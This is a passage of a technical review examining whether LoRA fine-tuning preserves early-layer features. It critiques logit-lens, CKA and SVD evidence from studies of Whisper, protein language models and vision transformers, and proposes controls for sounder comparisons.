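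The study of the network's interior used large-v2, whose encoder has 32 layers, and 100 validation recordings, 25 from each class.

### How much each layer contributes

Ma and colleagues first measured how much each layer adds to the residual stream, following *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025). Let x be the stream at a layer and u the vector that the layer's attention or MLP part adds to it. The relative contribution is ‖u‖/‖x‖. They also computed the cosine similarity between u and x, which is positive if the addition reinforces the stream and negative if it partly cancels it. They subtracted the frozen encoder's values from the LoRA encoder's.

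The differences were negligible in the early layers and grew with depth. In the upper layers, attention's contribution grew more than the MLP's, and the cosine similarities became increasingly negative relative to the frozen encoder.

This measurement is the study's most direct support for the preservation claim. The frozen encoder has the same weights as the base model, so the measurement compares the base and adapted encoders on the same recordings, without using the classifiers.

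This is still an indirect measure, because an addition can keep its length and its angle to the stream while its content changes completely. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a base layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. After fine-tuning, the layer instead adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to both the stream and the old addition. The relative contribution is 0.1 and the cosine similarity is 0 in both models, so the measured difference is zero. This is unlikely to happen in every early layer, so the result is still some evidence that these layers change little. But Ma and colleagues could have measured the change directly, as the length of u′ − u divided by the length of u, where u and u′ are the layer's additions before and after fine-tuning.

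The growth in the later layers is harder to attribute to the adapters there. The MLPs have no adapters, so their contribution to the growth must come from changes in their inputs, and some of attention's contribution may too.

Ma and colleagues interpret the negative cosines as LoRA suppressing features that are irrelevant to emotion. Csordás and colleagues also treat a negative cosine as a sign of erasure, but they caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions. They also caution that when a layer erases one feature while writing another, the cosine will show only the erasure. Even if the layers do erase features, the cosine doesn't identify which ones, so it can't show that they were irrelevant to emotion.

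### The prediction curves

For the lens readings, Ma and colleagues applied each model's trained classifier to every layer of its encoder, which gave a distribution πₗ over the four emotions at each layer ℓ. They compared πₗ with the model's final prediction π_L by computing KL(πₗ‖π_L) and the prediction overlap, which is how often the top emotion at layer ℓ matches the final one.

In the frozen encoder, the KL divergence fluctuated in the early layers, reached a minimum near layer 27 and rose again towards the top. The overlap began to rise around layer 23 and later declined. In the LoRA encoder, the KL divergence stayed high and fairly flat through the early and middle layers, then dropped steeply to a very low value. Its overlap was steady and higher than the frozen encoder's until about layer 27, then rose sharply to near-perfect agreement.

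Ma and colleagues conclude that LoRA keeps the early layers in a "stable yet unspecialized" state and leaves the decision to the late ones. It's fair to say that the prediction becomes readable in the late layers, but it doesn't follow from the curves that the early layers stay stable and unspecialized.

A high KL divergence in the early layers means that the final classifier can't get the final answer from those layers. This would be true whether they still held Whisper's general speech features or the adapters had scrambled them.

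A flat early curve isn't evidence that an encoder has preserved its pretrained features. The frozen encoder's early layers still contain those features, since nothing in the encoder changed, yet its early curve is the volatile one. If the two encoders had the same early activations, the difference between their early curves would have to come from the classifiers and the final predictions, and if the activations differed, the preservation claim would be false.

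The classifier also uses very little of the information in the stream. In the standard version of this Whisper classifier, the projection and the final layer are both linear, and only the differences between the four emotion scores matter. The prediction therefore depends on at most three independent directions in the averaged vector of 1,280 numbers. Everything else in the early layers could change without affecting the curve.

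A flat KL curve with steady overlap could even come from a classifier that gives the same answer for every recording. If early activations look nothing like those the classifier was trained on, its output may depend mostly on features that all recordings share. If it always outputs "neutral" at layers 1 to 20, and the model's final answer is "neutral" for 30 of the 100 recordings, the overlap would be 30% at each of these layers. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *DecoderLens* of what the output stage can supply by itself. They trained a small model to solve logic formulas, and its decoder still produced correctly formatted answers when given random noise.

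KL divergence also depends on how confident the final prediction is. Suppose the early reading is uninformative and gives each emotion 25%. If the final prediction gives one emotion 97% and the others 1% each, the divergence is 2.08 (using natural logarithms). If it gives one emotion 70% and the others 10% each, the divergence is 0.43. The LoRA model is more accurate and may well be more confident, which would raise its early curve even if its early layers were no different.

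At the last layer, the prediction read from the layer should match the final prediction, so the KL divergence must be zero and the overlap perfect. The close agreement at the top of the LoRA curve is therefore expected, and the informative part is where the rise begins. For the same reason, the frozen curve must return to zero at the last layer, whatever it does just below.

If it doesn't, the lens may be leaving out a step the model performs. The formula in the Whisper study applies the projection and classifier to the layer's vector and doesn't include the encoder's final normalisation. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, found this normalisation crucial when they fed intermediate encoder layers to Whisper's decoder, which otherwise struggled to produce coherent text. Leaving it out could explain a rebound that continued to the last layer.

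Both measures also track agreement with the model's final prediction, which may be wrong. The frozen large-v2 encoder had an overall accuracy of only 0.588, so an intermediate layer's prediction could be correct even when it differs from the final one. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), which applies a trained classifier to the intermediate layers of image models, instead records the layer at which the correct class first becomes the top prediction. This measure could also be used for emotion classes.

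### Two separately trained classifiers

The two curves aren't directly comparable because each encoder has its own classifier. The base encoder's classifier was trained on that encoder's top layer, while the other was trained together with the adapters, so it and the top layer could adjust to each other. A difference between the curves at layer 10 may reflect the encoders, the classifiers or both.

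A simple control would be to apply the LoRA classifier and the frozen model's classifier to both encoders. If LoRA preserves layer 10, each classifier should give nearly the same output on layer 10 of the base encoder as on layer 10 of the adapted one. This control would compare the encoders using the same classifier and require no new training, but it would test preservation only in the few directions that the classifiers use.

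A researcher could test whether the early layers contain information about emotion by training a new probe at each layer of both encoders, with the same labels and amount of training. A tuned lens would instead measure how well each layer predicts the model's final answer after correcting for that layer's coordinates. If the tuned lens also showed a sharp rise at layer 27, a mismatch between the early layers and the classifier would be a much less likely explanation for the late rise.

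Ma and colleagues have one piece of evidence that does not rely on the classifier. They applied t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points on a flat map while keeping near neighbours close together, to activations from models with adapters of rank 8, 32 and 64. At every rank, recordings of different emotions were mixed together in the early layers and formed clearer groups in the deeper ones. The groups were most distinct at rank 64, while anger and happiness still overlapped badly at rank 8.

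This only loosely supports the late-change claim about task information, because a t-SNE map mostly reflects whatever dominates the distances between points. In early layers, that could be the speaker's voice or the loudness of the recording. Emotion might still be readable from a few weaker directions that form no visible groups on the map.

### What the SVD and CKA results measure

The rest of the Whisper study examines the adapters themselves. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a table of activations into independent directions, each with a singular value that measures how much of the activity lies along it. Ma and colleagues counted how many directions they needed to capture 90% of the activity. After training, they needed an average of 2.9 for the outputs of A, about 5.5 times fewer than for a randomly initialised adapter. For the outputs of B, they needed 10.4 times fewer.

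An adapter with room for 32 directions concentrated most of its activity in about three. The gradients of A became 1.7 times more concentrated than in the untrained adapter, while those of B spread over more directions. Ma and colleagues describe A as a compressor and B as a "precision reconstructor". These figures are averages over all layers and attention heads, so they can't show whether adapters in early layers do less than those in later layers.

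Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. For each set, it builds a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are the same, apart from rotation and overall scale.

CKA is a common way to test preservation, but Ma and colleagues use it to compare the outputs of A with the outputs of B inside the same adapted model. The scores, which were between 0.8 and 1, don't bear on the preservation claim because they don't compare the base and adapted models. High scores are expected here because B's output is a fixed matrix times A's output, and both lie mostly in a few directions.

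The same comparison for the gradients of A and B gave scores from strongly positive to negative. Ma and colleagues take the negative scores to mean that A and B pull in opposite directions during training, but a negative CKA score doesn't mean that. Reversing the sign of every activation in a set leaves the similarities between its inputs unchanged, so two exactly opposite sets have a CKA of 1. Standard CKA can't be negative, although bias-corrected estimates can fall slightly below zero when two sets have little in common.

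### Late readability in models without LoRA

Even if the late rise in the Whisper curves is real, it could come from the base model, since predictions also become readable late in many models without an adapter.

Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten random examples from a set of school maths problems. Around the middle of the network, the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction started to fall, and the overlap between each layer's five most likely tokens and the final five started to rise. Later layers, apart from the last few, also contributed less to the residual stream, and skipping later layers hardly affected the model's computations for future tokens. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the current prediction.

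Fine-tuning did little to change this division. The instruction-tuned version of the same model still differed sharply between its halves. Csordás and colleagues also fully fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. Their overall measure suggested that the model used more of its depth after training, but individual examples showed only marginal changes, mainly at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

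The pattern isn't universal. Qwen 3 32B seemed to use all its layers and began combining information across token positions only around layer 40. The depth at which a fine-tuned model's predictions become readable may therefore depend a good deal on its base model.

In untuned Whisper, too, intermediate outputs become readable only in late layers. Glazer and colleagues took outputs from intermediate layers of the large-v3 encoder, which also has 32 layers, applied the final normalisation and passed them directly to the decoder. They tested 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Up to about layer 22, the decoder mostly produced nothing or isolated punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes produced fluent text that matched only the start of the recording. For a speaker who began "Yes, I need repose", the output from layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Repetition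 loops appeared from layer 27, and only the last two layers produced fluent, correct transcriptions.

But when Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the same encoder, they could identify which of four accents a speaker had from layer 22 with 97.0% accuracy. The best results for the speaker's gender came at layer 25 (94.6%), and those for clean versus noisy recordings at layer 27 (90.0%). So a layer from which the decoder could write almost no text still contained detailed information about the speaker's voice. An early layer in the LoRA encoder could contain just as much, even if the decoder can't produce readable text from it.

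How late a correct prediction becomes readable also depends on the model and the reading method. Langedijk and colleagues, who introduced this method of reading an encoder through its decoder, found that the middle encoder layers of the Whisper model they studied already gave approximately correct transcriptions. In Flan-T5, a text model, the middle layers gave countries' capital cities more accurately than the top layer did, provided the question was capitalised normally.

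The strongest sign of inheritance is in the Whisper study's curves. The frozen encoder agrees most with its final prediction near layer 27, which is also where the LoRA encoder's overlap starts to rise sharply. Both encoders have the same pretrained weights, and only the LoRA encoder has adapters. Large-v2 probably already makes information useful for emotion recognition readable at about that depth, then shifts towards transcription in its last layers. If so, LoRA's main visible effect is that the prediction keeps improving after layer 27 instead of getting worse.

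This would still be a real late change, but a narrower claim than saying that LoRA makes the model postpone specialisation. It is only a hypothesis. Reading both encoders with the same classifier would test it, as would a comparison with full fine-tuning, which the study doesn't include. If full fine-tuning produced the same rise at the same layer, there would be little reason to attribute the rise to LoRA.

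### Lens readings of fine-tuned language models

Part of the comparison problem doesn't arise with language models, because LoRA normally leaves their output matrix frozen, so the same head can be applied to both the base and the adapted model. This head also uses far more of the residual stream than a four-class emotion classifier does, because it must distinguish tens of thousands of tokens.

*Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential* (2025) also reports a late rise, with the probabilities of correct answers in a LoRA-tuned Llama 3.1 8B jumping at a certain "boundary layer". But untuned Llama models also form their predictions late, so the jump alone doesn't show that LoRA is why the task is handled there. Showing that would require a comparison with the untuned model's curve on the same questions.

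An experiment by Belrose and colleagues comes closer to testing preservation. They trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B, then applied its corrections to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own output head. Compared with a lens trained on Vicuna itself, the transferred lens increased the KL divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general web text. On chat conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

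Corrections learned on the base model mostly worked on Vicuna, so the features that the lens uses kept roughly the same form throughout the network. This is better evidence for preservation than a high early KL divergence, because the corrections should have failed in the early layers if fine-tuning had rearranged their coordinates. However, Vicuna's fine-tuning changed all the weights, so the result can't be credited to LoRA. Repeating the experiment on a LoRA-tuned model, with results for each layer, would be a useful test of the preservation claim.

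Researchers can also apply the logit lens to the change in activations caused by fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random text, then uses the lens to find which tokens the difference promotes. An AI agent tries to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from these results. The traces are readable even though the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning task, so narrow fine-tuning can alter a model's activations on inputs far from those it was meant to affect.

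A list of meaningless tokens from an early layer would again be ambiguous, because the drift might contain no information about the task or might encode it in coordinates that don't suit the output head. Measuring the size of the drift doesn't require a lens.

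## Comparing base and adapted activations layer by layer

The most direct way to test whether LoRA preserves early-layer features is to run the base and adapted models on the same inputs and compare their activations at each layer. Studies that do this usually find that the early layers stay very similar and the later ones diverge. But full fine-tuning produces the same pattern, and some models don't show it. CKA, the usual similarity score, can also stay near 1 even when many features have changed.

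### How linear CKA works

To compute linear CKA at one layer, researchers record both models' activations on the same inputs. This gives two tables, X for the base model and Y for the adapted one, with a row for each input or token and a column for each coordinate of the activations. After subtracting each column's mean, they compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries.

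CKA compares two tables of pairwise similarities, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot product between every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine between the two tables when each is treated as a long vector. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) credits the measure to Kornblith and colleagues (2019) and gives a more general form, in which other similarity functions can replace the dot product.

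CKA stays the same if you add the same vector to every row of a table, rotate all the rows together, or multiply them all by the same non-zero number. It does change if you stretch some directions more than others.

CKA's invariances make sense for comparing networks trained separately, whose coordinates are not expected to match. They are less helpful here because the adapted model's frozen weights still read each feature from its original coordinates. If early adapters swapped two coordinates of the residual stream, CKA would still be exactly 1, but the later frozen layers would read one feature in place of the other.

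CKA would also be exactly 1 if an adapter added the same vector to every token's activations, even though that vector could make the model answer "yes" to every question. The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text may be partly a constant vector like this, since they appear whatever the text is about.

Because the base and adapted models share coordinates, researchers can also measure relative drift directly, which would detect both of the changes above. This is arguably a better measure than CKA for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, and there is little reason to report CKA without it.

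### High scores despite lost features

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1. Fine-tuning keeps the first exactly and replaces the second with an unrelated signal of the same variance. Dividing each matrix product by the number of inputs gives

- XᵀX: 100 and 1 on the diagonal
- YᵀY: 100 and 1 on the diagonal
- YᵀX: 100 and 0 on the diagonal

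with zeros elsewhere. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999.

The layer has lost one of its two features, but the score has barely changed. The score weights each feature by the square of its variance, so the first feature counts 10,000 times as much as the second.

CKA can miss an even larger change when the layer has more features. Suppose the layer has one feature of variance 100 and a hundred features of variance 1, and fine-tuning replaces all hundred of the smaller ones. Half of the total variance is now unrelated to the base model, but CKA is still 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. Drift, the direct measure, is much more sensitive. If all the features average zero, the typical drift is 14% of the typical activation length in the two-feature case and 100% in this one.

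CKA can also fall when every feature survives. Suppose fine-tuning keeps both original features but makes the weaker one ten times stronger, so that its variance rises from 1 to 100. CKA drops to 0.71, although a probe could read both features as well as before. A low score shows that the layer arranges the inputs differently, but not that it has lost information.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before computing CKA would make the score in the first example 0.5, which fairly describes losing one feature out of two. But real activations also have many directions that contain little except noise, and this correction would give them as much weight as the useful ones.

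Reconstructed activations can score well on explained variance and still lose information the model needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied π0.5, a robot-control model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, represented as 50 action tokens at a time. They averaged the activations over the 50 tokens, trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages and wrote its reconstructions back into the model. The autoencoder captured more than 95% of the variance, but the success rate on simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Averaging had removed the differences between tokens that distinguish approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task.

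The 95% probably refers to the averaged activations, in which case it couldn't register what the averaging had removed. Anyone who averages activations over tokens before computing CKA runs the same risk. (This experiment edits a model that is already fine-tuned, so it is evidence about similarity scores rather than about LoRA.)

### Early and late layers in protein models

Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, compared activations across 14 protein language models from seven families, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Protein language models are transformers that learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text.

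Zeisler and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six tasks: predicting stability, solubility, the brightness of a fluorescent protein, binding for each of two proteins, and secondary structure (which parts of a protein fold into helices or sheets). They used both full fine-tuning and QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits, with rank-8 adapters. They repeated every run with three random seeds, then computed CKA at every layer on proteins held out from training, using individual tokens rather than averages.

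Their main comparison is between the QLoRA model and the fully fine-tuned one. The table shows the similarity between the two models, averaged over tasks and seeds.

| Model family | Where QLoRA and full fine-tuning differ |
| --- | --- |
| Profluent-E1 (three sizes) | Hardly at all, apart from a modest drop in the final layers |
| ProtT5 | Near the final layers |
| ProtBERT | In the second half of the network |
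| ESM-2 (five sizes) | Generally more with depth, but the 650M model differs much more in its middle-to-late layers, and the 3B model stays fairly similar through the middle |
| ESMC (two sizes) | From an earlier depth than ESM-2, then by a moderate amount in all remaining layers |
| Ankh3 Large | Much as in ESM-2 and ESMC |
| Ankh Base | In the early and middle layers, with the two models becoming similar again at the end |

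These CKA scores compare the two tuned models with each other, not with the base model. If the score is 1 at some layer, both models may have kept the base model's activations, or both may have changed them in the same way. The high scores in early layers therefore don't establish preservation by themselves.

Low scores are more informative. CKA is a cosine, so each score corresponds to an angle, and angles obey the triangle inequality. If two tuned models have a CKA of 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart, so at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the base model, a CKA of at most 0.87. In Ankh Base, then, at least one of the two methods must have changed the early and middle layers appreciably. The same is true of the layers where ESMC and ESM-2 650M diverge.

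In their supplement, Zeisler and colleagues compare the fine-tuned models with the pretrained ones, which is the comparison that tests the preservation claim. They report very high CKA near the first layers for nearly all models, after both QLoRA and full fine-tuning, and larger differences in the middle and late layers. They also conclude that QLoRA generally changed the activations less than full fine-tuning did.

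This is good evidence that early activations usually stay close to the base model in this kind of network, although CKA is insensitive to weak features. It is much weaker evidence that LoRA is the reason, since early layers also stayed similar when all the weights were trained. Zeisler and colleagues suggest that early layers may stay stable because LoRA adds new, prominent directions to the weight matrices, but LoRA can do this at any depth, so this doesn't explain why early layers in particular would be stable.

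Some of the differences between models could also come from the training settings. Full fine-tuning of ESM-2 3B and ProtBERT used a tenth of QLoRA's learning rate on all three tasks for which the study lists settings. Full fine-tuning of Ankh Base used ten times QLoRA's learning rate and a quarter of its batch size on the brightness task, but the same settings as QLoRA on the other two. Ankh and ProtT5 were difficult to train and gave variable results, so the unusual pattern in Ankh Base may partly reflect unstable training.

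Quantisation is another possible cause. Rounding the frozen weights to 4 bits changes the activations before fine-tuning begins, so a difference between a QLoRA model and the original base model combines the effects of rounding and the adapters. Running the rounded base model without adapters would separate the two effects, but Zeisler and colleagues do not describe such a comparison.

### Task information in the base models

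The protein study also tested how well each layer groups proteins by the property that the model was trained to predict. For each protein, the researchers averaged the token vectors at a layer, found the ten other proteins with the most similar averages and used the mean of their measured values as the prediction. They scored these predictions by their rank correlation with the true values. (For secondary structure, they instead predicted the most common type of structure in each protein.)

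In nearly every architecture, the scores were low in the early layers and rose with depth after both kinds of fine-tuning. The pretrained models showed the same broad rise before any fine-tuning, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears for the late-change claim about task information. Zeisler and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly amplifies an organisation that was already there.

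The early layers also differed between families. In ESMC, they grouped the proteins about as well as all the later layers except the last, but in ESM-2 they did worse. QLoRA models generally scored below fully fine-tuned ones, and for most models the gap was largest in the later layers. Ankh Base was again an exception, with higher scores under QLoRA. So the choice of fine-tuning method seems to affect how strongly a layer groups proteins by the trained property more than which layers do so.

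A nearest-neighbour probe has no parameters to train, so it can't learn the task by itself, which makes a high score easy to interpret. But the dominant directions largely determine which points are neighbours, as in the t-SNE maps of Whisper, so a low score in an early layer doesn't prove that the information is missing.

A probe can score highly on information that the model doesn't use. Grant and colleagues found that linear probes on late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in robot models whose behaviour often barely depended on the prompt.

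### Larger weight changes but smaller activation changes

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for image recognition in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They used a vision transformer with 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11, and compared the pretrained model with versions adapted by LoRA and by full fine-tuning. Their training tasks had at most ten labelled images per class.

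Layer 0 stayed highly similar to the base model under both methods. In layers 9 to 11, full fine-tuning lowered CKA considerably more than LoRA did. As in the protein study, the two methods differed mainly in the late layers. If these two studies are typical, LoRA preserves more than full fine-tuning mostly in the late layers, where full fine-tuning makes its largest changes. Full fine-tuning also changes the early layers little, although the common view credits LoRA with protecting them.

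LoRA changed the weights at least five times as much as full fine-tuning did, even though it changed the late activations less. The norm of the weight change in a block was between 0.4 and 1.0 for LoRA and between 0.01 and 0.07 for full fine-tuning. Both methods changed the weights of later blocks more than those of earlier blocks, and the relative increase was steeper for full fine-tuning.

The random starting matrix A can account for much of this mismatch. LoRA's first gradient step passes through the random rows of A, so most of the weight change lies in directions that the training example doesn't use. To change a layer's output for that example by the same amount as a full fine-tuning step, the LoRA update needs a norm about √(d/r) times as large, where d is the number of inputs to the layer and r is the adapter's rank. In a vision transformer with 768 inputs per layer and rank-8 adapters,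 that is a factor of about ten. Later training can align the update better with the inputs, so this is only a rough guide, but a difference this large makes weight norms a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

Luo and colleagues interpret the large changes in late layers as an advantage of full fine-tuning. They think it reshapes high-level features more flexibly, while its small weight changes limit overfitting. Their accuracy results don't show an advantage over LoRA. With the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, full fine-tuning averaged 81.0% and LoRA 81.2%. In a separate test over 6,000 tasks, the averages were 76.8% and 77.7%. Both differences are small but favour LoRA, so the larger changes in late layers were apparently not necessary for good performance.

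### Changes that depend on the task

Which layers fine-tuning changes also depends on the task, as Merchant and colleagues showed in 2020 with a BERT parsing model. Their method was closely related to CKA, which also compares two tables of pairwise similarities.

The protein study reports a similar case. In the smallest ESM-2 model, the activations from QLoRA and full fine-tuning were highly similar in early layers and moderately similar in later ones, with much the same pattern on every task. In the 3B model, the pattern varied by task. The QLoRA and fully fine-tuned models were nearly identical at every layer on solubility, but diverged more, and from an earlier layer, on brightness and one of the binding tasks. Zeisler and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room for different tasks to change different parts of the network.

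There is a less interesting explanation for the solubility result. Across the study, both methods generally performed poorly on solubility, stability and that same binding task. If neither solubility run learned much, both would have stayed close to the base model and therefore to each other. In general, a model that has learned little will look well preserved, so a CKA curve is hard to interpret without the accuracy of the model that produced it. (This can't be the whole story, because the binding task was also difficult and its two models did diverge.)

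*SliceFine* (Kowsher, Polat and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why some tasks need a larger update than others, although its method is not LoRA. It trains a few rows or columns of an existing weight matrix and keeps the other entries fixed, without adding new matrices. It usually moves to a different set of rows or columns after 500 training steps.

SliceFine and LoRA are closely related. Changing r columns of a matrix is the same as adding a product BA, where B is free and A is fixed, and each row of A picks out one input coordinate. The update to one slice therefore has a rank of at most r, as in LoRA, but SliceFine is restricted to particular coordinates, whereas LoRA can use any r directions. When SliceFine moves to a new slice, it keeps the changes to the old one, so the total update can reach a higher rank. With single-column slices and ten moves, for example, the rank could be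 as high as 11.

According to Kowsher and colleagues, the necessary slice width depends on how concentrated the base model's activations are. If a few directions account for most of the variance on the new data, as the researchers expect in familiar domains, a single row or column is often enough. Unfamiliar data spreads the variance over more directions, so it needs wider slices.

The same quantity affects how to interpret CKA. Linear CKA compares centred tables of dot products between inputs' activations. Kowsher and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of such a table are proportional to the variances of the activations' main directions. If a few directions account for most of the variance, they also determine almost the entire score. CKA may therefore be least sensitive on familiar data, where small updates work best.

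This would matter less if the dominant directions were also the ones the task needs, as Kowsher and colleagues argue they usually are. However, their practical estimate of how many directions a task needs uses only the variance of the activations, not the labels. Two tasks on the same inputs would get the same estimate, even if one depended on a strong direction and the other on a weak one.

### Small samples, outliers and constant tokens

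With too few inputs, linear CKA gives high scores to activations that have nothing in common. If both tables contain independent random noise with p coordinates and n inputs, the typical score is about

p / (n + p).

With 1,000 coordinates, the score expected from pure noise is 0.91 for 100 inputs, 0.50 for 1,000 and 0.09 for 10,000. A researcher who compared one 1,280-number vector for each of 100 recordings, the number of recordings used to study Whisper's internals, could get a score of 0.93 from noise alone.

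Real activations are usually concentrated in fewer directions than p, so the bias is smaller than this formula gives. But the concentration, and therefore the bias, can differ between layers, which could create a false trend with depth. Bias-corrected versions of CKA remove most of the problem. The bias is probably minor in the protein study, because every protein contributes many tokens and the researchers projected the activations to fewer dimensions before comparing them. However, tokens from one protein are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count.

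A single unusual input can also determine the score. For example, if a feature's values in the base and adapted models are unrelated across 1,000 inputs, with a variance of 1 in each model, CKA will be close to zero. If one of those inputs instead has a value of 100 in both models, CKA rises to about 0.83, although the values for the other 999 inputs are still unrelated.

CKA can also be low when the two models agree on almost every input. If their activations match exactly on 999 of 1,000 inputs, but the remaining input has a value of 0 in the base model and 100 in the adapted one, CKA falls to about 0.09. Special tokens that mark the start or end of a text are a likely cause, because their activations can be much larger than those of ordinary tokens. Computing CKA with and without these tokens is an easy way to check.

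Comparing activations only at the start token causes a different problem. Encoders such as BERT place a classification token at the beginning of every text. Before the first layer, its vector is the same for every input, because the token and its position are always the same. Subtracting the mean leaves only zeros, so CKA becomes zero divided by zero. Software that adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid an error will return 0. The embedding would then appear completely changed between the base and adapted models, even if it were identical in both.

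Ogawa and colleagues use CKA in a way that could run into this. They choose which layers should receive LoRA adapters by computing

importance of layer i = 1 − CKA(Rᵢ₋₁, Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ₋₁ and Rᵢ are the activations entering and leaving the layer. In encoders, they use only the classification token. A CKA of 0 between the embedding and the first layer's output would give that layer the highest possible importance for every task. They leave the first layer of encoders out of the selection, probably for this reason. Their score also compares a layer's input with its output inside one model, so it measures how much the base layer transforms its input. It doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changes the layer.

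In models that generate text, each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a fixed start token has the same activations whatever text follows it. CKA at that position is therefore undefined at every layer, and researchers who compare one position per text need to choose a later one. Ogawa and colleagues use the last token.

### Controls for a sound comparison

A sound test of preservation compares the base and adapted models' activations at the same layer on the same inputs, and reports direct drift alongside CKA. It should use both held-out task data and general text, since Merchant and colleagues found much less change on text unrelated to the task. It should compare what each layer adds to the residual stream as well as the stream itself, because accumulated drift can make the later layers look more changed even if every adapter has the same effect.

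The report should state how many inputs and tokens were used, how special tokens were treated, and whether the score was bias-corrected. Shuffling the rows of one table pairs each base activation with an adapted activation from a different input, which shows what score unrelated data would get at that layer. Results for each task should appear separately, because an average would hide the difference between a task that leaves the network almost untouched and one that changes it from layer 5 onwards.

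To learn whether LoRA itself preserves anything, researchers also need to compare it with a fully fine-tuned model that performs about equally well on the task. Matching the learning rates is not enough, because the same rate affects the two methods differently. For QLoRA, the comparison should also include the quantised base model without adapters.

The control that studies most often lack is a seed-to-seed baseline, which compares, at each layer, two models trained with the same method but different random seeds. Suppose QLoRA and full fine-tuning have a CKA of 0.90 at layer 20. If two QLoRA runs also have a CKA of 0.90 with each other, the methods differ no more than two runs of one method do. The protein study trained three seeds per method, enough to check this, but it paired each QLoRA run with a full fine-tuning run and does not describe comparing runs of the same method.

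Comparing runs with two different seeds can also show how much of the drift from the base model is repeatable. If the two drift vectors have the same length and the cosine between them is c, the distance between the adapted models is √(2(1 − c)) times that length. When the drifts are in unrelated directions, c is about 0 and the adapted models are about 1.41 times as far from each other as each is from the base model. When c is 0.9, they are only about 0.45 times as far apart.

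Drift that recurs across training runs is more likely to come from the task or the training data, while the rest depends on the random starting values and the order of the examples. This distinction matters most in the early layers, where drift is usually small. Later layers could use even a 1% drift as a signal if it points the same way in every run, though it would barely affect CKA. A 10% drift that changes direction between runs is less likely to matter, although two runs can also learn to use different directions for the same purpose.

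## Whether adapters reuse base-model features or add new ones

The activations of two adapted models can drift equally far from the base model's in different ways. One model might use an existing base-model feature more strongly, while the other might represent something in a direction that no base-model feature used. In the first case, the early features could survive despite the drift, so the size of the drift doesn't show whether LoRA preserves them.

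The weights of trained adapters suggest that LoRA mostly strengthens connections that were weak in the base model, sometimes so much that they become stronger than most of those learned in pretraining. There is little evidence on whether early and late layers differ in this respect. The most detailed study of the features themselves, on the language model Gemma-2-9B, draws conclusions that go beyond its evidence.

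### What the update amplifies

SVD, which Ma and colleagues applied to activations, can also split a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part maps one input direction v to one output direction u, with strength σ. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the frozen matrix W₀ already connected the input and output directions of a trained update to one of GPT-3's attention matrices. The table gives the norms.

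| | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W₀ along the update's directions | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| W₀ along its own strongest directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| W₀ along random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| The update itself | 6.91 | 3.57 |

At rank 4, the pretrained weights W₀ connected the update's input and output directions 16 times as strongly as random ones, so training had found structure already present in W₀. This connection was only 1.5% as strong as W₀'s own strongest ones, and the update was more than 21 times as large as this connection. At rank 64, the update was only about twice as large. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA amplifies features that pretraining learned but did not emphasise.

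"Amplifies" overstates W₀'s contribution to the rank-4 result, since nearly all the strength in those directions came from fine-tuning. The measure also doesn't distinguish a new feature from a new connection between existing features. Suppose W₀ sends feature 1 to output 1 and feature 2 to output 2, each with strength 10, and an adapter connects feature 1 to output 2 with strength 5. W₀ has a strength of zero along the update's directions, even though it already used both feature 1 and output 2.

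These numbers come from layer 48 of 96, so they don't show whether early adapters amplify more or less than late ones. Hu and colleagues also compared adapters trained at rank 8 and rank 64, and found that the leading directions overlapped substantially while the others did not. They repeated this comparison at layers 1, 32, 64 and 96 and report the same pattern. Early adapters therefore seem to learn something repeatable, which is mild evidence that they do something useful.

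### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) give a different picture of the same kind of update in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They decomposed each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and looked at the ten strongest singular vectors of the tuned matrix. They called one of these vectors an intruder dimension if it had a low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix.

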